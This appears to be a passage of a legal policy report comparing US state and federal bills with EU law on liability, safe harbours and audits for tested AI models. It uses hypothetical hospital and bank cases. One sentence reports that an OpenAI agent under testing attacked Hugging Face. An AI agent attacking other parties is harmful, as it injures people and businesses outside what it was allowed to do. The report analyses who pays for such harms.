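
### Why SB 3444 stalled

OpenAI initially backed the bill. The year before, Lehane (2025) had promoted a related idea on the company's behalf in a letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. The letter, as its title suggests, concerned compliance with state regulation, while SB 3444 used a similar principle to protect developers from lawsuits.

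Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are usually liable whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness would hold developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil thought developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little.

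OpenAI changed its position in May. *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, from the AI news site Transformer, quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support the bill's safe harbour. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help harmonise safety rules, and had been "silent" on liability. Her explanation is hard to accept in full, because the immunity was the central provision of a short bill that its sponsor had called "an initiative of OpenAI".

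The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) has not reached a vote. After repeated extensions of its committee deadline, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. It will die when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it before then.

Both companies endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which the legislature passed the same month. It requires large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as California and New York already do. The Illinois bill adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which gets access to everything it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency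 management agency can see the report, and the public gets a summary. By July, Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill.

The Assembly committee's account of SB 315 mentions no legal protection in exchange for the audit. The auditor checks whether the company followed the Act and its own framework. An audit that found a material departure would help a claimant, for the same reasons that a bad government test result would. A good audit would help a developer less than it seems, because the framework the company followed may itself be weak.

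SB 315 also undermines the case for offering immunity in exchange for cooperation, because a legislature gains little from that trade if the largest developers will accept compulsory audits. Anthropic went further in June, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a power to block the release of dangerous ones. OpenAI had its own reasons to support SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company sees the nearly identical laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation of a national standard.

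### Connecticut, Virginia and other states

Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot for independent verification organisations (IVOs) in May 2026. Four months later, Newsom signed the California law that McNerney's office called "first-in-the-nation" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five IVOs. Each will propose which harms it covers, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure that risk. The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031.

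A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope that the state approved. In the hospital case, the developer could tell the jury about the verification if an IVO had verified the model for cyberattack risks, but not if the IVO had checked only for privacy risks. The verification has no effect in enforcement cases that the attorney general or state agencies bring.

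Most regulatory safe harbours do the reverse, protecting a company from the regulator but not from private lawsuits. Connecticut's approach makes sense if the state worries that a private verifier's opinion might constrain its own officials. But the Act may leave developers slightly worse off than no statute would, because without it a developer could ask a judge to admit a relevant verification in any case, including one the attorney general brought.

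Fathom, which promotes the IVO model around the country, says verified companies gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits and therefore have a meaningful incentive to take part. CBIA, the state's main business association, disagrees, objecting in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that the pilot offers no "true legal safe harbor" and could lead to compulsory verification later. CBIA is right that the pilot gives little protection. Companies may still want verification to reassure customers, which would test the California committee's view that trust is a sufficient reward.

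The Act has sensible safeguards. An IVO must reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, and suspend the verification if necessary. The state can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods.

Another safeguard is badly drafted. The rules on evidence do not apply to a company that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. Legislators presumably meant to take away such a company's right to use its verification in court. But the same rules also keep verification out of the state's enforcement cases, so the exception, read literally, would lift that restriction for the companies that least deserve it. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

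The University of Connecticut must report on the pilot by 31 January 2029, 16 months after it starts. Lawsuits usually take longer than that, so the report may show how many companies took part but probably won't show whether verification affected any verdict.

Virginia considered a similar scheme but ordered only a study, which gives developers no legal protection. VPAP's *HB797* (2026) shows that the original bill would have let IVOs apply for licences from the state's information technology agency. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible, including whether anyone can measure the risks well enough. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026.

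Legislators in Ohio and Minnesota have also proposed bills on the subject. Minnesota's two-year session closed in May 2026, and any bill that had not passed by then expired. Ohio's legislature can still pass bills until the end of December.

The auditing profession may not be ready for any of these schemes. In a letter about another California bill, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the network of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said it had no common procedures or professional rules. The groups have an interest in delaying audits, but the problem they describe is real. If a state gave strong legal protection for an audit before auditors had agreed on what a good one involves, courts would have little basis for telling a serious audit from a superficial one.

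### Texas protects companies from its own regulator

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it forbids companies from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation the company cannot cure.

Under the Act, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. It also has a defence if it finds the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework without finding the violation is not enough. A voluntary government test might count as testing, since the Act does not limit who does the testing. Colorado's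 2024 AI law also rewarded companies for following NIST's framework, but the state replaced that law in May 2026.

The Texas defence encourages companies to look for violations without reducing injured people's rights. The Act gives them no new right to sue, but it leaves existing tort claims unchanged, so the hospital patient could bring the same negligence case as before. The defence is of limited use to developers because the Act mostly punishes intentional wrongdoing, and a developer that merely overlooked a weakness in its model would seldom need a defence.

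### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a basis in statute and have it license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year to check whether they complied with the Act and whether their safety frameworks were adequate, so a developer could not do well just by following a weak framework. CAISI could refer problems to the attorney general.

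The Assembly committee's summary of the draft mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that do well. Developers might instead gain a moratorium on state AI laws, which Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, describes Obernolte as offering in return for compulsory transparency. Hashim argues that after Illinois passed SB 315, a federal deal would also have to include third-party audits, and the draft includes them.

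The hospital patient could still sue for negligence under ordinary tort law if a moratorium covered only state statutes about AI. But if it covered any state "requirement", developers would argue that a jury's verdict is one, as Medtronic successfully did in *Riegel*. Congress could avoid years of litigation with a clause that expressly preserves common-law claims, like the one in the vehicle safety statute.

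Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House science office for a temporary waiver of federal rules that hinder it. The company would first have to explain its product's risks and how it would manage them. The waiver would reduce the company's regulatory liability, but an injured person could still sue under state tort law. The waiver might even weaken the company's position in court. A medical device maker excused from an FDA requirement, for example, would struggle to argue that the same requirement blocked a patient's claim.

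Other federal proposals would expand liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. That would settle whether AI systems are products, which state courts have mostly left open, and would help the hospital patient with her claim over the missing filter. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate draft that would create new liability for developers and deployers and displace state AI rules. The CLAIM Act, proposed in October 2026, would also widen liability. By contrast, the RISE Act would give developers immunity from some claims if they disclose information about their models.

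If Congress expanded liability, a safe harbour for tested models would become more valuable to developers, and legislators could ask for more in return. They could require a developer to pass a demanding test and fix any problems the testers found, whereas SB 3444 required only access.

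## How does European law treat tested and certified AI?

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities must presume that a company following an official AI standard has met the requirements the standard covers. An injured person can still sue that company under the new Product Liability Directive, and it may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product. Member states cannot offer companies immunity from these claims, or a cap on damages, in return for testing.

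### The presumption of conformity

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It applies to any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. Other rules cover general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

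The EU has regulated many products in a similar way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Each standard for the AI Act will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

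A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption to the requirements the standard covers. If a standard covered accuracy but not human oversight, a company would have to prove separately that its oversight was adequate. Regulators can rebut the presumption with evidence that the system falls short.

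No harmonised standard yet exists for general-purpose models. Until one does, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance under the European Commission's *Article 53*. The Commission published the code in July 2025. But codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Following the code is therefore good evidence of compliance, but the Commission does not have to presume that the developer complied. Developers that reject the code, as Meta did in 2025, must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

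The Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Under the code, developers should normally have independent outsiders test these models too. A test by CAISI or the British institute might help a developer show that it had done this, but would not amount to European approval.

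The code also requires developers to decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A claimant's lawyers could later use records of these decisions to work out whose documents to ask for.

Unlike CAISI, the Commission does not depend on developers' consent. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first requests for information about three weeks later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received them, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, who spoke to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready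 for Advanced AI?*

Testing and certification under the EU's AI Act do not decide private lawsuits. Under *Recital 9* of the Act's preamble, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, existing rights to compensation for defective products remain "unaffected and fully applicable". Illinois's SB 3444 would have granted immunity to developers that agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements, although following them brings no immunity in Europe.

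### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The EU therefore postponed the requirements through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
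|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market from that day |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
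| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The delay gives the standards organisations time to finish, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). It also gives companies a reason to release products early, because a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

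### The Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive to cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, rather than 9 December.

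Liability under the directive does not require carelessness. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. As with an American design claim, careful testing is therefore not a defence in itself.

The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Most American state courts have left open whether software is a product. Information is not a product under the directive, so errors in an e-book are not covered. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for any defects.

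Only individuals, not businesses, can claim compensation. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that leads a user to self-harm. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

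Several rules help claimants who cannot see how a product works. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also keep trade secrets confidential and make the defendant present technical material in an understandable form. Disclosure orders matter more in Europe than they would in the United States, because many European countries have nothing like American discovery. A government test report in the developer's files would be an obvious document to request. The directive does not give the claimant a right to the testers' own copy, because it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

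The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The harm resulted from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Another rule suits AI particularly well because it applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

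A manufacturer that follows every safety rule gets no matching presumption in its favour. Compliance is normally just evidence, as in American product liability law. It is a complete defence only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. For example, if a law required medical software to delete patients' allergy records every day, and the software therefore recommended a drug to which a patient was allergic, the manufacturer could use this defence. The defence would rarely apply to a harmonised standard, because standards are voluntary and the manufacturer could have chosen a safer design.

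A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The court looks at the most advanced knowledge accessible, not at what the manufacturer actually knew. A clean result from CAISI would therefore not establish this defence if a published study had already described the flaw. It is less clear whether a classified finding would defeat the defence, because a court might not consider it accessible.

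The defence also weakens over time for a developer that can still update its model, because the model remains under its control and the relevant knowledge keeps growing. Even if the original version was certified, the developer generally remains liable for defects that its updates introduce or that remain because it failed to supply a necessary safety update.

The hospital patient injured in the cyberattack would have a stronger case in some respects under European law than under American law. The directive does not allow a manufacturer's liability to be reduced because a third party contributed to the harm, so the criminal's involvement would not weaken her claim in that way. But she would first have to persuade the court that the coding assistant was defective. In deciding that, the court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, but the directive's examples of misuse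 involve inattentive machine operators and children, not criminals.

The directive also stops member states from offering developers the kinds of protection that American lawmakers have proposed. Neither a contract nor a national law may limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the directive. The 1985 law let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products, but the new one does not. France, for example, could not give a tested developer immunity from these claims, or a cap like the one in the SAFETY Act, unless the EU changed the directive. France would have more freedom over ordinary negligence claims, which national law still governs.

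### One certificate under two laws

Suppose a European software firm uses a developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that reads patients' records and recommends drug doses. The firm starts selling the tool after August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for medical devices start to apply. The firm follows the harmonised standards, and a notified body assesses the tool under both the medical-device rules and the AI Act. The developer follows the code of practice. A hospital buys the tool, which recommends 5 milligrams of a drug for a patient instead of 0.5. A nurse gives that dose, and the patient suffers €1 million of losses.

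Both companies might avoid a fine. When the regulator investigates, the firm can rely on the presumption of conformity, so the regulator must find evidence that the tool failed to meet the Act's requirements or point to a requirement that the standards did not cover. If the Commission asks about the model, the developer can cite its adherence to the code.

The patient can still sue them both. The firm can show the court its certificate, but the patient can answer that the public is entitled to expect a dosing tool not to recommend ten times the correct dose. That looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect. If an overdose typically causes injuries like hers, the court would presume causation as well. She could also rely on a presumption of defect if the firm had left out the activity logs that the AI Act requires, or refused to hand over its test results. As with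 the PIP breast implants, the certificate would carry little weight if the tool on sale differed from the one the certifier had examined.

The patient can sue the developer as the maker of a component if the model was defective and made the tool defective. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the firm's design, for example if the firm's software removed decimal points before sending records to the model. If both companies are liable, she can collect the full €1 million from either, and they can argue over how to divide it between them. A contract could settle that division but could not reduce what either owes her.

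If she had been injured before August 2028, she could not have relied on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because they would not yet have applied. She could still have cited the mandatory requirements in the medical-device rules. Someone injured by a less regulated product might have no such requirements to cite, so the postponement affects some lawsuits as well as regulators.

### What developers must disclose, and what deployers must do

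The AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than most American discussions do. Under the Act, the developer and the software firm are both "providers", because each supplies AI under its own name. Only the hospital, which uses the finished tool, is a deployer.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 53, a developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. It must keep this information up to date, but can protect trade secrets. It does not have to give those companies its full evaluation results, which go to regulators on request. The firm in the example therefore has no clear right to see a government test report. But if the report described frequent dosing errors and the developer didn't tell the firm about them, it would be hard to argue that the firm had a good understanding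 of the model's limitations. Developers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Once the high-risk requirements apply, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty.

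A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the high-risk system. A hospital would do this if it used a general office chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The chatbot's original provider would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, describe known failure modes and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and many companies will probably include such a clause in their terms. The clause would protect them less under the Product Liability Directive, because courts consider foreseeable use and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

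The provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that explain its accuracy, its known risks and how people should supervise it. A deployer, such as a hospital, must follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the system. It must also monitor the system's performance, normally keep logs for at least six months, and ensure that any data it controls is suitable. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess how certain stand-alone systems would affect people's rights before using them.

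These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk requirements, in December 2027 or August 2028. Employers must already support staff in learning about AI, but the Omnibus weakened this duty by making clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

A hospital that neglects its duties could face a fine, and a patient might use the breach as evidence in a negligence claim under national law. The hospital would not normally be liable under the Product Liability Directive, because it did not make the tool. But it could be liable as the manufacturer of a modified tool if it substantially changes the original without the manufacturer's involvement, for example by retraining it to recommend doses for children. The hospital would then avoid liability only if it proves that the harm came from a part the modification did not affect.

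### The liability law that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 alongside its revision of the product liability rules. The directive was meant for national claims based on fault, which could include a deployer's. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Artificial intelligence and liability* gives the example of a claim over unlawful discrimination by an algorithm. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output, but the claimant would still have had to establish the fault.

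The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the decision "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that if a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable.

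The charger example is a better argument for the Product Liability Directive, which already makes manufacturers pay for defective software, than for a new law. The case for a new law is stronger for losses the directive doesn't cover. When OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, the victim was a business, so it could not have claimed under the directive. The agent was also still in testing, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

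Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which have yet to take effect. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said that the Act is enough to deal with the risks from AI agents, Jahangir reports. Waiting to see how the new rules work before adding more is reasonable, but the AI Act cannot replace a liability law, because it does not compensate the people or companies that AI has harmed.

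## Do the duties to warn and disclose move to deployers?

A developer does not pass its duties to deployers by letting the government test its model. The duty to warn shifts mainly when the developer tells the deployer about a danger. The developer has then often done what the law requires, and the deployer must act on the warning, but a developer that withholds the finding usually stays responsible. Contracts can shift more of the cost to deployers, and a Senate bill called the RISE Act would shift still more. In 2026, however, several judges and legislators moved towards making developers pay.

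### When a warning to a professional is enough

Drug companies do not usually have to warn patients directly. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a company meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a company for failing to properly warn doctors about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight.

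The rule does not apply if the company knows that no doctor will be able to weigh the risk, as in some mass vaccinations. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court also refused to let a company rely on the rule after it advertised a contraceptive directly to women. A developer that sold a model to hospitals while promoting it to the public as a health adviser could face the same objection.

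Courts have mostly limited this rule to drugs and medical devices. Suppliers of other products rely on the "sophisticated user" rule, under which a company need not warn trained people about dangers they should already know about. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim from an air-conditioning technician who had inhaled toxic gas. The court reasoned that someone with his training should have known that heating the refrigerant produces the gas.

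A supplier must do more when the buyer is the expert and someone else is hurt. William Webb developed cancer after handling asbestos pipe from Johns-Manville, a company that knew the dangers of asbestos very well. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the same court sided with him against a firm that had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville. Such a supplier must warn the buyer or sell to one that already knows of the specific danger. It must also have good reason to rely on the buyer to warn the people at risk.

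A developer would often fail that test. Most deployers know that AI makes mistakes, but few know what government testers found in a particular model, because CAISI publishes little. If officials classified the finding, the developer could not lawfully pass it on, so it could not defend itself by showing that it had warned the deployer. These rules also cover only failure-to-warn claims, so the hospital patient could still argue that the developer should have fitted a stronger filter.

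Once the developer passes on a finding, the deployer is more exposed to liability. If a bank receives notice of a flaw and changes nothing, its customers can use that as evidence that the bank was careless.

### A sound part in someone else's product

A company that supplies a sound part is not normally liable when another company builds a dangerous product with it. Under the Restatement, the supplier is liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier substantially helped integrate it into the finished product's design and that integration made the product defective.

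This rule protected DuPont after a small company, Vitek, used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996 because Teflon had many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. By then some suppliers were refusing to sell to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials further protection.

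Like Teflon, a frontier model has thousands of uses that its maker did not choose. But Teflon had the properties DuPont described, and the harm came from using it in jaw implants. When a model writes attack code or makes up a drug dose, the failure is often in the model itself, and the rule then does not protect its developer. Developers also weaken their position when they send engineers to help a customer build its product, because a court could treat that as taking part in the design.

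The Supreme Court narrowed the rule further for maritime cases in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, and sailors later fell ill. The court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, it has reason to know that the part will make the combined product dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. By analogy, a developer whose agent needs a customer's passwords to be useful might have to explain what the agent could do with them. State courts do not have to follow a maritime ruling.

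### Colorado divides the duties by statute

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given both developers and deployers a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. Deployers would have had more duties than developers, including running risk-management programmes, assessing their systems' impact and reporting discrimination to the attorney general.

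A large AI developer challenged Colorado's AI law, which contained those duties, in federal court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on the developer's side, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

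The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It creates a chain of disclosure:

- The developer must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, its known risks and limitations, the kinds of data behind it, and how people should review its output.
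- The deployer must tell people that it uses the system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days.
- The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, but the deployer need only pass on what the developer has supplied.

If a test found errors in loan decisions, those errors would be a known limitation that the developer would have to describe. But CAISI's published agreements concentrate on national security, and this law would rarely cover a finding about cyberattacks.

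Frontier developers can avoid much of the law through how they describe their products. A chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using it for them. The maker of a component is exempt if another company builds the component into a covered system without the maker's knowledge. If a bank ignored such a policy and used a general chatbot to screen borrowers, it would have a deployer's duties but no right to the developer's documents.

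The law also requires courts hearing claims under the state's discrimination laws to divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* therefore advises developers to set out their intended uses clearly. Clear statements help careful deployers, but the liability rule also gives developers a reason to define those uses narrowly.

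Complying with the disclosure rules does not excuse a breach of any other law, so an honest warning does not make discrimination lawful. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. Most healthcare providers are exempt from these rules except when making employment decisions.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 that offers developers a much more generous bargain. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its AI makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement. Doctors and lawyers would qualify, but a company that let AI answer its customers without a professional would not.

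To get this immunity, a developer must publish two documents before the product goes into use. The "model card" describes the product's training data, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards. The "model specification" contains the main instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden ones. The developer may remove trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must give written reasons for doing so. It must also give professionals clear documents on the product's known limitations, the ways it can fail and the uses it suits.

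The developer evaluates its own product, and the bill does not require an outside test. The developer's model card need only be as rigorous as those of its competitors, so a superficial card might be enough if all of theirs are superficial too.

A voluntary government test could make the immunity harder to keep. A developer that discovers a serious new way its product can fail has 30 days to update its documents. It loses its immunity if it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm. If CAISI reported such a flaw on 1 March and the flaw injured a doctor's patient on 20 March, the developer would probably still be immune unless its silence was reckless, even though it knew of the flaw and the doctor did not. If the finding were classified, the developer might be unable to publish it, and the bill has no exception for that.

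The RISE Act's immunity is broader than the learned-intermediary rule. Under that rule, a drug company that warns doctors can still face claims over a defective design. The Act would bar all state-law claims over the AI's errors, except those based on recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) stresses that professionals would remain responsible for their advice and for checking the AI's output. But the bill itself mentions these obligations only in its findings and definitions, and no operative clause makes professionals pay for the AI's mistakes. A client would still have to prove malpractice, which normally means showing that the professional was careless. If a careful doctor could not have spotted the error, the patient might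 recover nothing from anyone, and the bill would have shifted the loss to the patient rather than to the deployer.

The bill's supporters can reply that professionals would learn far more about the tools they use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that encourages companies to be open about their practices. Trading immunity for disclosure would be fairer if an independent tester had to check the model card, or if developers had to carry insurance. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Policy Soup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists it at committee stage.

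### Contracts and insurance

Developers can shift costs without a new statute. Their terms of use can prohibit risky uses, and contracts can cap what they owe a business customer. A contract can also include an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. If a bank indemnifies a developer, an injured customer of the bank can still sue the developer, but the bank must reimburse the developer for whatever it pays her.

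The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability, argues that developers routinely use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies that can hardly test or repair the model. There is little independent evidence on the terms of these contracts. According to figures from the contract-analysis company TermScout, which lawyers often cited in 2025, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and only 17% promise that their products comply with regulations. Those figures are consistent with the Institute's argument, but they do not show how often deployers agree to pay for injuries the model causes, which no published study appears to have measured.

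A liability cap matters most when one flaw harms many people. Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the model's mistakes cost the bank $50 million in compensation, the bank can recover at most $2 million from the developer. Large banks can negotiate better terms, but a local clinic usually has to accept the standard ones.

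Colorado's new law voids an indemnity if it would protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The ban does not protect a deployer that used the system in a way the developer never intended, provided the developer supplied the required documents. Developers and deployers can still buy insurance.

That insurance may be harder to find. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. If a small deployer's policy excludes AI and the developer is immune, the deployer may be unable to pay a large award in full, leaving the injured person with the rest of the loss.

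### Who pays when a bank's customer loses money

Suppose a bank builds an investment tool around a frontier model that the government has tested for hacking ability. A customer tells her licensed adviser that she will retire in 2027. The model misreads the date as 2037 and recommends a risky fund. The adviser relays the recommendation, and the customer loses $100,000.

She would ordinarily sue the bank, because her adviser owed her a duty of care and the developer had no dealings with her. Tort law rarely covers purely financial losses without such a duty. Much of the burden would therefore fall on the bank even without a special rule. The government test would not change this, because it did not examine how the model reads financial records.

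In the hypothetical case used to compare the mechanisms, the court also allows a claim against the developer. The jury finds the developer 40% at fault and the bank 60%, and each must pay only its own share, as in many states. If a rule or different facts clear the developer, the jury puts all the fault on the bank unless the table notes otherwise.

| Situation | Developer bears | Bank bears | Customer bears |
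|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| The developer had warned the bank about date errors, and the court accepts that as enough | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The model was sound, but the bank's own software had garbled the date | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The RISE Act applies, and the jury may not assign fault to an immune company | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The RISE Act applies, and the jury may assign fault to an immune company | $0 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
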